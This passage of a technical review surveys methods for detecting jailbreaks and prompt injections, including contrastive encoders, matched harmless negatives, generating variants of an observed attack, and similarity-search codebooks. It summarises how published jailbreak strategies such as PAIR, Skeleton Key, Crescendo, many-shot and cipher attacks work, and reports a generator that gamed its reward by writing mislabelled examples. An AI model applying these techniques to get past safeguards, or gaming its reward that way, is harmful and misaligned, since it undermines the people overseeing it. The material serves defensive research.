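∂*L<sub>i</sub>*/∂*z<sub>i</sub>* = (1/*τ*) [Σ<sub>*p*</sub> (*q<sub>ip</sub>* − 1/|*P*(*i*)|) *z<sub>p</sub>* + Σ<sub>*n*</sub> *q<sub>in</sub>* *z<sub>n</sub>*],

where *n* runs over the negatives. Gradient descent moves the anchor in the opposite direction, away from each negative in proportion to its share. The poem has a share of 0.27 and the cooking question a share of 0.002, so nearly all of the push is away from the poem. A negative that lies close to the anchor, like the poem, is called a hard negative.

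A lower temperature makes the loss concentrate more on hard negatives. At a temperature of 0.1, the poem has 148 times the influence of the cooking question, compared with 1.6 times at a temperature of 1. This helps when harmless look-alikes are the main difficulty, but it also makes label errors more harmful, since an attack mislabelled as benign is likely to be a very hard negative.

Older contrastive methods used fewer comparisons at a time. The triplet loss compares an anchor with one positive and one negative:

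*L* = max(0, *m* + *d*(anchor, positive) − *d*(anchor, negative)).

The triplet loss is zero when the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is by at least the margin *m*. Many triplets therefore don't change the encoder, and developers have to search for difficult ones. The supervised contrastive loss uses every text in the batch and automatically gives the difficult ones more influence.

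The contrastive loss compares texts with each other, whereas cross-entropy compares each text with a set of class weights. The gradient of cross-entropy fades once a text is safely on the correct side of the boundary. The gradient of the contrastive loss vanishes only when all the positives have about equal shares and the negatives have almost none, so this loss can keep tightening a class that a classifier already labels perfectly. That is a reason for caution, since Kornblith and colleagues found that image encoders with tighter classes were generally less useful for new classes.

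An encoder trained with a contrastive loss also needs a classifier to decide whether a prompt is malicious. Khosla and colleagues apply the loss to the output of a small extra network, discard that network after training, then freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its output with cross-entropy. Their method reached 81.4% accuracy on ImageNet, 0.8 points above the best published result for the same type of network. But ImageNet has more than a million labelled images, so the result doesn't show how well the method learns from eight examples.

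The loss can only use pairs that occur in the same batch, which brings back the problem of dilution. Suppose a developer mixes eight new attacks into 200,000 old records and draws random batches of 32. A batch that contains one new attack will contain a second only about one time in 900. If any two malicious texts count as a positive pair, the loss will mostly pull the new attack towards old attacks of other types. If the two texts must share an attack type, the new attack will usually have no positive pair in its batch. The developer therefore has to build batches that each contain several new examples.

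### Results on ordinary text

Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts*, turned this idea into a widely used few-shot method called SetFit. It has two steps:

1. Draw random same-class and cross-class pairs from the labelled texts, with targets of 1 and 0. Fine-tune a sentence encoder until the cosine similarity of each pair is close to its target.
2. Embed the original texts with the tuned encoder, and train a logistic regression on the embeddings.

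The SetFit paper's default is 20 pairs of each kind per class, or 80 pairs for a detector with two classes. SetFit does not use the supervised contrastive loss, and its second step is ordinary cross-entropy training.

Tunstall and colleagues compared SetFit with fine-tuning RoBERTa-Large, using ten random training sets for each task. With 8 examples per class, SetFit averaged 62.3 over five datasets, compared with 43.0 for RoBERTa. With 64 per class, the averages were 75.3 and 69.7. On the dataset closest to malicious prompts, which contains spam and ordinary emails, SetFit scored 90.1 and RoBERTa 85.0 with 8 examples per class, but the scores were nearly equal with 64, at 96.1 and 95.9.

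The two methods also started from different encoders. SetFit's had already learned from many sentence pairs to place similar sentences close together, while RoBERTa had only learned to predict missing words. SetFit performed better with an encoder about a third the size, which is useful to someone choosing a tool, but its advantage could have come from contrastive fine-tuning, a better starting encoder, or both.

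*Contrast Is All You Need* (Kilic, Bex and Gatt, 2023) compared SetFit with ordinary fine-tuning on sorting contract clauses into 100 types. Both methods used the same encoder, a version of BERT trained on legal texts. SetFit had an average F1 of 0.63 over the types with 4 examples per type, while ordinary fine-tuning had 0.52 with up to 50. However, both fine-tuning runs made only one pass over their data, with a single random seed. Ordinary fine-tuning often needs longer training to become stable, so the baseline may have been weak.

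A developer can also train with both losses at once. Gunel, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning*, minimized

*L* = (1 − *λ*) *L*<sub>CE</sub> + *λL*<sub>SCL</sub>,

where *L*<sub>CE</sub> is the cross-entropy, *L*<sub>SCL</sub> the supervised contrastive loss and *λ* the weight between them. The best results usually came with *λ* = 0.9 and a temperature of 0.3. With 20 labelled texts in total, adding the contrastive term raised RoBERTa-Large's accuracy from 65.0% to 75.7% on QNLI, where the model has to decide whether a sentence answers a question. With 1,000 texts, the gain was only 0.6 points.

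Most of the gain on QNLI did not come from comparing pairs. The contrastive term also scales each embedding to length one and divides by a temperature. To test these two changes without the pair comparison, Gunel and colleagues replaced the contrastive term with a second cross-entropy term that kept both. The table gives the accuracy in percent with 20 labelled texts.

| Training loss | Film review sentiment | QNLI | Whether one sentence implies another |
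|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.9 | 65.0 | 39.3 |
| Cross-entropy, with scaling and temperature added | 86.5 | 75.1 | 40.8 |
| Cross-entropy and contrastive loss | 88.1 | 75.7 | 42.7 |

Scaling and temperature accounted for 10.1 of the 10.7 points gained on QNLI, but for less than half of the smaller gains on the other two tasks. Training on pairs added between 0.6 and 1.9 points.

Gunel and colleagues also used about 500 additional labelled texts, which a defender would not have, to choose *λ*, the temperature and the best training runs. They averaged only the three best of ten runs, so a single attempt with 20 examples would probably do worse.

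Another of their experiments is closer to updating an existing detector. They first trained RoBERTa on the full set of film reviews, then fine-tuned it on 40 Amazon product reviews. The contrastive term raised average accuracy from 87.4% to 90.3% and reduced the standard deviation from 6.4 to 0.6 points. Both tasks were about sentiment, though, so they were more alike than cipher attacks and role-play attacks are.

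### Prototypes on a contrastively trained encoder

In November 2026, *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* tested this kind of training on malicious prompts. Its detector, JDPI (Jailbreak Detection with Prototype Inference), starts from a sentence encoder and trains it on about 16,000 pairs per dataset. The loss is

*L* = log(1 + Σ<sub>*p*</sub> Σ<sub>*n*</sub> e<sup>*λ*(*s<sub>n</sub>* − *s<sub>p</sub>*)</sup>),

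where *s<sub>p</sub>* is the similarity of a same-class pair, *s<sub>n</sub>* that of a cross-class pair and *λ* a scale. Unlike SetFit's loss, it sets no target for any pair and only requires same-class pairs to be more similar than cross-class ones. JDPI then divides each class into several clusters, stores the centre of each, and compares an incoming text's distances to the nearest malicious and benign centres.

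Qiu and Li, who developed JDPI, tested it on four datasets, which cover single prompts, questions with their answers, and conversations that hide a request in word-substitution ciphers. Contrastive fine-tuning raised JDPI's accuracy by 9.1 to 18.0 percentage points and that of a logistic regression on the same embeddings by 3.8 to 12.6 points. The prototypes therefore depend more on the better encoder than the regression does.

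Qiu and Li measured these gains against the untuned encoder. They did not also fine-tune it with cross-entropy, so the experiment doesn't show that a contrastive loss is the better way to adapt it.

With the tuned encoder, prototypes did worse than logistic regression on new texts from the same dataset, by 0.3 points on two datasets, 1.8 on the third and 5.6 on the cipher conversations. The logistic regression had an advantage because it trained on between 2,880 and 36,000 labelled texts that JDPI did not use.

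The order of the methods changed when Qiu and Li trained on one dataset and tested on another. Over the 12 possible transfers, JDPI's average accuracy was 71.9%, 1.59 points higher than logistic regression's. JDPI flagged 32.6% of benign texts, compared with 47.3% for logistic regression, but it missed 26.1% of malicious texts, compared with 16.7%. The average AUC was 0.769 for JDPI and 0.764 for logistic regression, so the two methods ranked texts about equally well. Much of the difference in accuracy may come from their different thresholds for flagging a text.

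Almost nine tenths of JDPI's total advantage comes from the three transfers from one source dataset, the cipher conversations. After training on those conversations, the logistic regression flagged 72% to 91% of benign texts in the other datasets. Over the other nine transfers, JDPI's average lead was only about 0.2 points. Qiu and Li used a single random seed, so a difference that small could easily be chance.

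JDPI was developed using 1,488 to 15,846 labelled texts per dataset. The experiment is therefore evidence that contrastive training can prepare an encoder for use with prototypes when labels are plentiful, but it doesn't test whether the method can learn a new attack type from a few examples.

### Should all attacks form one class?

JDPI labels the examples in its pairs only as malicious or benign, so training moves the embeddings of a role-play attack and a cipher attack closer together. That suits a detector that only has to separate the two classes, but it may also erase differences between attack types that a later prototype for a new type might need.

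*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a detector that uses much narrower groups. Its training data began as 1,000 safe and unsafe cases from public datasets, which a language model rewrote in other formats, such as a long conversation or a log of an AI agent's actions, to produce 8,482 texts. Two texts are positives only if they come from the same case and have the same label, so even two attacks are negatives if they come from different cases. Each batch contains two versions of each of 16 cases, so every anchor has a positive. A separate cross-entropy loss teaches the detector which texts are unsafe.

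Pham and colleagues tested the detector on three benchmarks whose formats or safety rules were new to it. They also replaced the contrastive loss with four alternatives. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Loss added to cross-entropy | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |
| Triplet | 68.9 | 64.7 | 73.8 | 69.1 |
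| Agreement between predictions for the same case | 66.4 | 64.4 | 74.3 | 68.4 |
| Prototype for each case | 62.2 | 62.3 | 72.4 | 65.6 |
| Prototype for each class | 49.0 | 46.0 | 53.8 | 49.6 |

Using one prototype for all unsafe texts and another for all safe ones gave by far the worst results. Pham and colleagues explain that unsafe cases involve very different harms, tools and kinds of interaction, so a single prototype for them is too coarse. A log of an agent leaking private data has little in common with a request for malicious code, and the encoder may have to discard useful details to bring them together. Giving each case its own prototype avoids most of this problem but still averages the different versions of that case.

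Removing the contrastive loss from UniGuard lowered its average F1 from 68.7 to 48.2. UniGuard also has a loss that keeps its confidence in line with its accuracy. Without that second loss, adding the contrastive loss raised the average from 55.7 to 69.2. Few comparisons on safety data keep the encoder and the training texts the same, as this one does.

However, the third row of the table suggests that distances between embeddings were not essential. The loss in that row only requires the detector to give similar predictions for different versions of the same case, and it did almost as well. Knowing which texts are versions of the same case may be what matters, and any of the three best losses can use that information. The experiment also tests detection of known kinds of harm in new formats after training on thousands of texts, rather than detection of a new attack type from a few examples.

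A developer might try to train the encoder to separate malicious from benign texts and also one attack type from another. Qiu and Li tried something similar in a second stage of training, where they grouped the malicious texts into clusters and trained the encoder to push these apart while still separating malicious from benign. On WildGuardMix, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, the clusters became much more distinct over five rounds, but the separation between malicious and benign weakened, and JDPI's AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.961. On the question-and-answer dataset, it fell from 0.877 to 0.833. Logistic regression's AUC fell less, by about 0.01 on each dataset.

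This doesn't prove that separating attack types is a mistake, because the clusters came from an algorithm and may not correspond to real techniques. Qiu and Li also measured detection of familiar kinds of text, and keeping types apart might still make it easier to add a new one later.

*Multi-level Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) offers a way to reduce the conflict by giving each level of a label hierarchy its own output space and contrastive loss. The loss for the narrow classes uses a low temperature to separate them completely, while the loss for the broad classes uses a higher temperature so that all negatives contribute more evenly. In a prompt detector, the narrow classes could be attack types and the broad ones malicious and benign. No published work appears to have tested this on malicious prompts.

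### Choosing harmless look-alikes

A defender with only a few attacks can still choose which harmless texts to pair with them. Harmless texts that share the attacks' style or topic make harder negatives than random ones, and they keep the encoder from relying on that similarity to detect attacks. A low temperature in the contrastive loss increases the influence of hard negatives in the batch.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) measured how much such examples help linear probes detect injections in the emails, files and web pages an AI agent reads. In the usual training data, the harmless examples come from other points in the same conversations as the injections, so a probe can learn where injections tend to appear instead of what they contain. A simple classifier given only seven numbers describing position and text length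 had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test.

The researchers added two kinds of matched harmless example. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a look-alike has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. The table gives the median share of harmless cases flagged across six language models. The harmless instructions in the last column, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, were not in any probe's training data.

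| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| With both | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Each kind of example mainly removed the shortcut it was chosen to address. Clean twins barely reduced false alarms on look-alikes, so a defender has to work out which harmless features the known attacks share and find benign texts with each one. The probes used logistic regression rather than a contrastive loss, so the improvement came entirely from the choice of negatives, and a defender can also get it with cross-entropy.

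Training with matched negatives also led to more missed attacks. In applications that were new to it, Kale and Vishwanath's final probe, which was also trained on attacks without special formatting, raised few false alarms. But at the default threshold, it caught only 58% of the unformatted attacks in those applications, compared with 89% for the same classifier trained on standard data. Its scores were lower overall in new applications, so a lower threshold might catch some of the missed attacks.

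Training on harmless look-alikes may also help only with look-alikes from a similar source. *PIDS-Bench* reports adding up to 419 harmless prompts with security-related wording to the training data of two injection detectors. The goal was to flag at most 10% of harmless look-alikes while keeping an F1 of at least 0.95 on the main test. Neither detector met this goal for look-alikes collected from outside sources with any of the four amounts tested, in any of five runs.

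### Few-shot tests on malicious prompts

No one appears to have published a test that gives SetFit or another contrastive method *k* examples of a withheld attack type and compares it with a well-trained cross-entropy classifier on the same encoder. Some projects come close to part of this comparison.

*Building a Bulletproof Prompt Injection Detector using SetFit with Just 32 Examples* (2024), a programmer's tutorial, applies SetFit to a public collection of 16,012 prompts. It splits the collection at random into training and test data, so the test data can contain the same kinds of injection as the training examples. The tutorial therefore doesn't test how well SetFit learns a new type.

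A model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, describes a detector designed to recognize new injections from a few examples. It uses a Siamese network, which passes two texts through the same encoder and compares the results. The developers report that it outperformed fine-tuning with cross-entropy, but this is weak evidence because the card doesn't give the number of examples, the attack types, or the baseline's settings.

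*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* still has the best few-shot result. Its detectors learned to catch multi-turn attacks from five to ten examples. Their training was partly contrastive, but the experiment has no cross-entropy baseline.

In the related task of detecting machine-written text, the better-scoring detector changed with the number of training examples. On DetectRL, one of the datasets that Duan and colleagues used, the contrastive detector CoCo scored 92.2% and ordinary RoBERTa 86.1% with 32 training texts. With 64, RoBERTa scored 99.4% and CoCo 89.8%, and with 128, CoCo was ahead again. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the changes in ranking may be noise.

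A fair test on malicious prompts would need many more runs, each with a different handful of examples. It should also include cross-entropy with scaled embeddings and a temperature, because those two changes accounted for nearly all of Gunel and colleagues' largest improvement.

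## Generating many variants of one observed attack

A defender who has one example of a new attack can use a language model to write more. The model summarizes the technique in the observed attack and applies it to other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this jailbreak proliferation. The defender still trains the detector with cross-entropy, but on about a thousand examples instead of one.

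Generated variants add information from the generator about which parts of the example matter, but no new observations of what attackers do. If the only known example is a request for help with hacking, written in Caesar cipher, a detector trained on that text alone could learn to flag ciphers, questions about hacking or messages of that length. A capable language model identifies the cipher as the trick and writes enciphered requests about fraud, drugs and weapons. With these in the training data, recognizing questions about hacking is no longer enough, and the detector has to use something that all the variants share.

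Peng and colleagues generate variants in four steps:

1. Give the generator one observed attack and a harmful request on a different subject.
2. Have it briefly summarize the strategy of the observed attack.
3. Have it write a new attack that applies the same strategy and structure to the new request.
4. Repeat this for many requests, label all the results malicious, and mix them with harmless prompts.

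Proliferation uses a language model to write close imitations of an observed attack, whereas automated red-teaming uses one to search for new and varied attacks. The generator works from one observed attack at a time, even when the defender has observed several, because Peng and colleagues assume that a defender can't tell which attacks belong to the same type.

### The Rapid Response benchmark

The benchmark's six strategies are all published attacks, and each altered version imitates an attacker adjusting a known method.

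| Strategy | How it works | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model rewrites a request until the target complies | Also translates some words, misspells sensitive ones and inserts random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program that the target has to complete | Hides it in a paragraph |
| Skeleton Key | Persuades the target to add a warning instead of refusing | Also tells it to begin by agreeing |
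| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request in Caesar cipher or ASCII codes | Uses Morse code |

Peng and colleagues ran every strategy on three separate sets of 100 harmful requests: one to produce attacks for training, one to test the same strategies, and one to test the altered versions. The attacks targeted GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, all protected by Meta's Llama Guard 2, which checks the user's input. A separate language model classified the answers as harmful or harmless.

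Llama-3.1-70B made 1,000 attempts at writing a variant for each strategy. Fine-tuning the guard on these variants, the observed attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts gave the best result of the study. With one observed example per strategy, the attack success rate, averaged over the three models, fell by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same strategies and by 93.6% on the altered versions.

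Some altered versions differ more from the original attack than others. Morse code replaces the entire alphabet of the cipher attack, while the many-shot attack only gets longer. The original many-shot attack never got past Llama Guard 2, so Peng and colleagues added the same sentence, addressed to the guard, to every example in it. A retrained guard could presumably catch both the shorter and longer versions by recognizing that sentence. The six changes differ so much that an average over them is a poor guide to how well the guard would handle any one of them.

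The test attacks also aren't adapted to the retrained guard. PAIR and Crescendo retry after a refusal, and a real attacker could keep trying against the new guard. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know about the method might design attacks around it, and leave this for further research.

### Five ways to use the variants

Fine-tuning the guard was one of five defences in the study, and all five used generated variants.

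In the second defence, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. It gets up to five tries to write a pattern that matches a given attack but none of a fixed set of harmless prompts. The system then blocks any prompt that matches at least one pattern.

The third trains a logistic regression on embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small general-purpose sentence encoder, and gives each harmless prompt five times the weight of an attack. The fourth leaves the guard's weights unchanged and adds the five most similar known attacks or variants to the guard's prompt. The fifth adds a reminder to the user's message before the protected model reads it. Claude writes the reminders in advance and tests that they stop a known attack without making the model refuse a harmless prompt.

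| Defence | Same strategies | Altered versions | Effect of adding variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | Attack success cut by 99.6% | Cut by 93.6%, the best of the five | Remaining attack success fell from 12% to about 1.3% |
| Regular expressions | Cut more than 15-fold | Much worse than on the same strategies | Remaining attack success roughly halved |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | Less effective than the two above | Much worse than on the same strategies | Remaining attack success roughly halved |
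| Similar attacks in the guard's prompt | Less effective than the first two | Lost less than regular expressions and logistic regression | No figure given |
| Added reminder | Less effective than the first two | Sometimes better than on the same strategies | Little improvement |

The first two columns of results are for one observed example per strategy. The last column averages over both test sets.

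Regular expressions probably did well on one test and badly on the other because a pattern that matches a template's wording catches every attack built from that template but can miss a reworded attack.

The logistic regression and the fine-tuned guard both train with cross-entropy on the same kind of data, so the loss can't explain the large difference between them, but their encoders can. The guard is an 8-billion-parameter language model that Meta had already trained to recognize harmful requests, and fine-tuning could adapt it further. The logistic regression used a far smaller, general-purpose sentence encoder that stayed frozen. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of size, earlier training and fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that a frozen encoder is always worse. A logistic regression on the guard's own activations might have done much better.

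The result may also seem to conflict with the warning from Kumar and colleagues that fine-tuning can distort a good encoder. But this guard trained on up to 12,000 texts rather than a handful, and on only a small set of adjustable numbers. Peng and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix *W* and replaces it in use with

*W* + (*α*/*r*) *BA*,

where only *B* and *A* change during training. With their rank *r* of 8, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers has 65,536 adjustable values instead of 16.8 million. This restricts how training can change the encoder, though it doesn't guarantee that the changes are harmless.

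### What the variants add

In the comparison without variants, Peng and colleagues repeated the single observed attack of each strategy until the training set was as large as the one with 1,000 attempts per strategy. Both versions of the guard therefore trained on the same proportion of attacks, so dilution can't explain the difference between them. The variety of the examples reduced the share of attacks that succeeded about ninefold, from 12% with copies alone to about 1.3% with variants.

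Generating variants can help with the problem of memorized exceptions. A detector can fit a thousand copies of one attack by memorizing that one text, but to fit a thousand variants about different subjects, it has to either memorize each one or find something they have in common. Finding a common feature is usually easier.

Fine-tuning on repeated copies still stopped about two thirds of the successful attacks, by a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that attacks in the two test sets were about equally successful before any retraining, in which case the cuts of 99.6% and 93.6% and the final rate of 1.3% imply a starting success rate of roughly 38%. Some of the improvement from copies may come from the harmless prompts, which were drawn from WildChat, the collection of real chatbot prompts also used to measure false alarms. Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on WildChat, and learning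 to recognize its ordinary prompts lets the guard use a stricter threshold without refusing more of them.

Peng and colleagues also varied the size of the generator, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Attack success against the fine-tuned guard was about 40% lower with the strongest generator than with the weakest, though it did not fall steadily in between. The other defences barely benefited. Generating more variants helped much more than using a larger generator.

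That result applies only to techniques that all the generators could more or less imitate. A model that can't write convincing classical Chinese would produce poor variants of Sangfor's attacks, however many it generated. The generator may also copy a technique correctly but misjudge how broad the attack type is. From one request in ASCII codes, it could infer that the type includes only ASCII requests or requests in any encoding. Peng and colleagues instructed it to follow the original strategy closely, which makes the narrow reading more likely. If the variants are all in ASCII codes, the guard has to generalize to Morse code without examples.

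### When a variant is not an attack

Some variants lose the harmful request they were meant to contain. In one example from Peng and colleagues, the generator was told to apply Skeleton Key to a request for bomb-making instructions. It instead wrote a request for help building an emergency warning device from household materials, which is harmless apart from the manipulative framing. Their method still labels such a text as an attack in the training data. They report that many variants were unfaithful but don't give the proportion. The guard clearly worked despite these errors in their experiment, perhaps because most of the labels were right.

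Label errors become more of a problem when a developer selects the most difficult variants. Selecting them is useful because training on variants the detector already catches with confidence hardly changes it. *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (2026) describes a system that finds the malicious prompts its detector gets wrong and puts them back into the training data. But when the detector correctly passes a harmless text that was mislabeled as malicious, that also looks like a miss. Suppose 50 of 1,000 variants labeled malicious are really harmless, and the detector passes all 50 along with 95 of the 950 real attacks. Selecting every apparent miss gives 145 texts, of which 34% are mislabeled, up from 5% before the selection.

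*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan et al., 2025) reports an extreme case of this. The paper trained a generator with reinforcement learning to write difficult examples, using the detector's cross-entropy loss as the reward. But the generator learned to raise the loss more easily by writing unsafe text when it was supposed to write safe text, and vice versa. This works because a wrong label can produce a much larger loss than a difficult example. A real attack that the detector gives a 0.3 probability of being malicious has a loss of 1.2, while an obvious attack labelled "safe" has a loss of 4.6 if the detector is 99% sure it is malicious.

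In a simpler version of their method, the researchers fine-tuned the generator on difficult examples and then used it to write 10,000 new texts. Training a small detector on these texts raised its F1 score by 2 to 3.5 points on three test sets. The score fell from 0.686 to 0.572 on the fourth, ToxicChat, which the researchers had most wanted to improve. However, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance over all thresholds, rose from 0.737 to 0.783 on ToxicChat. The detector had become better at ranking the ToxicChat texts but worse at classifying them with its fixed threshold.

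Filtering can remove some of the bad labels. When Ilin and colleagues chose examples for fine-tuning the generator, they discarded the 20% with the highest loss as probable errors and, from the rest, kept those that were harder than average. This filter is risky for a new attack type, because genuine examples of a technique the detector hasn't learned also have a very high loss. A person who reads a sample of the variants, or a second model that checks whether each one makes a harmful request, can tell errors from genuine examples better than a loss threshold can.

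This kind of pipeline learns from text that attackers write, so attackers can feed corrupted examples into its training data, as Huang, Chang and colleagues showed in *Rapid Poison* (2026).

### Harmless variants

In Peng and colleagues' training data, every harmless text came from WildChat, and every malicious text except the few observed attacks came from a generator. A detector could partly separate the two by recognizing the generator's style. The tests might not reveal this, because language models also wrote many of the test attacks. Peng and colleagues list the similarity between the attacking and generating models as a possible influence on their results.

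The choice of harmless prompts also limits what we can learn from the study about false alarms. All five defences refused more WildChat prompts than the original system did, though the increase was small for the fine-tuned guard. WildChat prompts are mostly ordinary requests, and the ones used here had been filtered for inappropriate content. Few of them would be harmless ciphers or stories framed like a PAIR attack, so a guard that blocked everything in Caesar cipher would barely raise the refusal rate on these prompts.

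A developer can also have the generator write harmless counterparts, as Sangfor does. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a guard for AI agents trained on such pairs. For each kind of risk, 74 open language models receive a written definition and produce risky texts and similar harmless ones. Later stages build on existing examples, translate the texts into other languages and verify the results. Using 74 generators should make it harder for the detector to rely on the style of any one of them, and using the same generators for both labels makes style less useful for telling the labels apart.

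*Fence* (2026) tries to make the generated texts more realistic. One language model writes them, and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. This should help when a developer has a fair number of real texts. But a single observed attack doesn't give either model much evidence of how other attacks of that type vary, and a generator that fooled the discriminator might only have learned to copy the example.

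### Use in Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of this approach on about 16,000 prompts from outside human testers who had tried to break an earlier set of classifiers. Anthropic split the prompts by date and generated variants of the earlier half. Training on these variants reduced attack success on the later half from 11% to 0.53%.

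Splitting by date is closer to a defender's situation than splitting at random, because the test attacks come after the training attacks. But the earlier half contains about 8,000 prompts, so this is not a few-shot experiment. The same testers may also have used similar techniques throughout. The report gives no result for training on the original prompts alone, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the variants.

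Creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one or two hours, although deployment could take days. The retrained classifier wrongly flagged 21.5% of biology questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, up from 17.9%. Anthropic expected that adding more harmless examples from advanced biology would correct this.

Anthropic also generates training data without starting from an observed attack. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how a language model writes prompts and answers from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, then varies their style and language. According to *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first classifiers trained this way reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Written rules are a natural source of examples of a new harm, because somebody can describe the harm before anyone has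 attempted it. Defenders usually can't describe a new form of attack until it has appeared, so proliferation starts from an observed attack.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still listed rapid response among its safeguards. It described rapid response as a range of measures that it chooses between, and did not say how often it generates variants. It had fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks found by its bug bounty and outside testers. The fixes had taken longer than it had hoped, so training a classifier evidently accounts for only part of the delay.

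A case from June 2026 shows the same trade-off between catching an attack and blocking harmless work. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Anthropic's model Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The announcement includes no figure for altered versions of the technique and no information on whether the training data included generated variants. Too many false alarms can take much longer to correct than a missed attack. In August, two months after the model's release, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut the rate at which biology questions were sent to a less capable model by about 85%.

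### Variants or metric learning?

The best method in the study by Peng and colleagues was ordinary fine-tuning on enlarged data. This weakens the argument that scarce examples require a different loss, because the method got very good results from one example per strategy by generating more from each. Duan and colleagues' work on machine-generated text also weakens that argument, since much of their method's gain came from generated rewrites rather than from the contrastive loss.

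But none of the five defences used prototypes or a contrastive loss, so the study can't show that cross-entropy is better than metric learning. The closest was the logistic regression, and its small encoder put it at a disadvantage. A developer could also combine variant generation with metric learning, by averaging the variants' embeddings to get a prototype or using the variants to form pairs for contrastive fine-tuning.

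A thousand variants of one attack would still be worth less than a thousand independent attacks. Suppose each variant's embedding is the true centre of the attack type, plus an offset common to all variants of the same observed attack, plus a random offset of its own. If the average squared lengths of the two offsets are *A* and *B*, a prototype made from *k* observed attacks with *m* variants each has an average squared error of

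*A*/*k* + *B*/(*km*).

Generating more variants reduces only the second term. With *A* = 0.12 and *B* = 0.08, one variant of one attack gives an error of 0.20, and a thousand variants of that attack still give 0.12. Five observed attacks with one variant each give 0.04. These numbers are invented, and variants would help more if most of the differences between attacks came from their subject, which the generator can vary freely. Still, the formula suggests why a defender should keep collecting real examples. The defences in Peng and colleagues' experiments also generally improved when given more observed attacks per strategy.

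A test of metric learning on a new attack type should therefore include generated variants. A contrastive method that beats cross-entropy on five raw examples may lose its advantage once both train on a thousand variants. The advantage may also grow, because more varied examples make more varied pairs. No published experiment on malicious prompts appears to have compared the two with the same variants, encoder and false-positive rate.

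## Using new examples without changing the model's weights

Even when a language model writes the training data, retraining and deploying a detector can take days. A defender can instead store the new example outside the detector's weights, where it takes effect as soon as the system can look it up. This also makes mistakes easier to undo, because an operator can delete a stored example but can't remove the effect of a single example from a retrained network.

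| Method | What the system stores | What happens when a prompt arrives | Added delay | How to remove an entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | Embeddings of known attacks, sometimes also of harmless texts | The system compares the prompt's embedding with the stored ones | One pass through an encoder and a fast search | Delete the vector |
| Examples in the prompt | Labelled texts and their embeddings | A language model reads the most similar examples along with the prompt | The search, plus a longer text for the language model to read | Delete the text and its vector |
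| Written rules | Rules in plain language, sometimes with a record of how often each was right | A language model reads the rules and applies them to the prompt | A longer text to read, and more if the model reasons before answering | Delete or reword the rule, along with any reports from which the system would rebuild it |

### Looking up similar attacks

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested a very simple similarity search. Their codebook is a fixed list of 13,811 unsafe English prompts, embedded with a multilingual encoder that places translations of the same text close together. The score of a prompt *x* is its cosine similarity to the nearest entry,

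*s*(*x*) = max<sub>*c*∈*C*</sub> *f*(*x*)·*c*,

where *C* is the set of stored embeddings, all of length one. The detector flags the prompt if the score reaches a threshold. Each embedding has 1,024 numbers, so comparing a prompt with every entry takes about 14 million multiplications, which is very little work for a modern processor.

Alanova and colleagues used four datasets, in English and in machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The table gives the share of attacks caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

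| Dataset | English | Translations |
|---|---|---|
| safe-guard-prompt-injection | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| prompt-injection-safety, the source of the codebook | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0, a broad set of unsafe content | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

The second row is surprising because the codebook came from the training half of the same dataset. The attacks resembled the stored ones, and at a looser threshold the detector caught 98.1% of the English ones, but it also flagged 80.1% of the harmless prompts. The codebook contains no harmless texts, so the detector can't check whether a prompt is closer to a harmless text than to an attack, as an ordinary nearest-neighbour detector can.

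Adding entries makes this worse, since a new entry can raise a prompt's score but never lower it. With a quarter of the codebook, the detector caught 94.8% of the English attacks in that dataset and flagged 63.2% of the harmless prompts. Adding the other three quarters raised the detection rate by about 3 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 17.

Alanova and colleagues also report that the codebook cut the number of successful attacks on this dataset by 96.2% on average, but they must have used a threshold that flags prompts much more readily than the one in the table. In one test with Russian prompts, five attacks succeeded, which was 62.5% of those that passed the filter, so only 8 of the 500 attacks had passed it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, about 390 would have passed.

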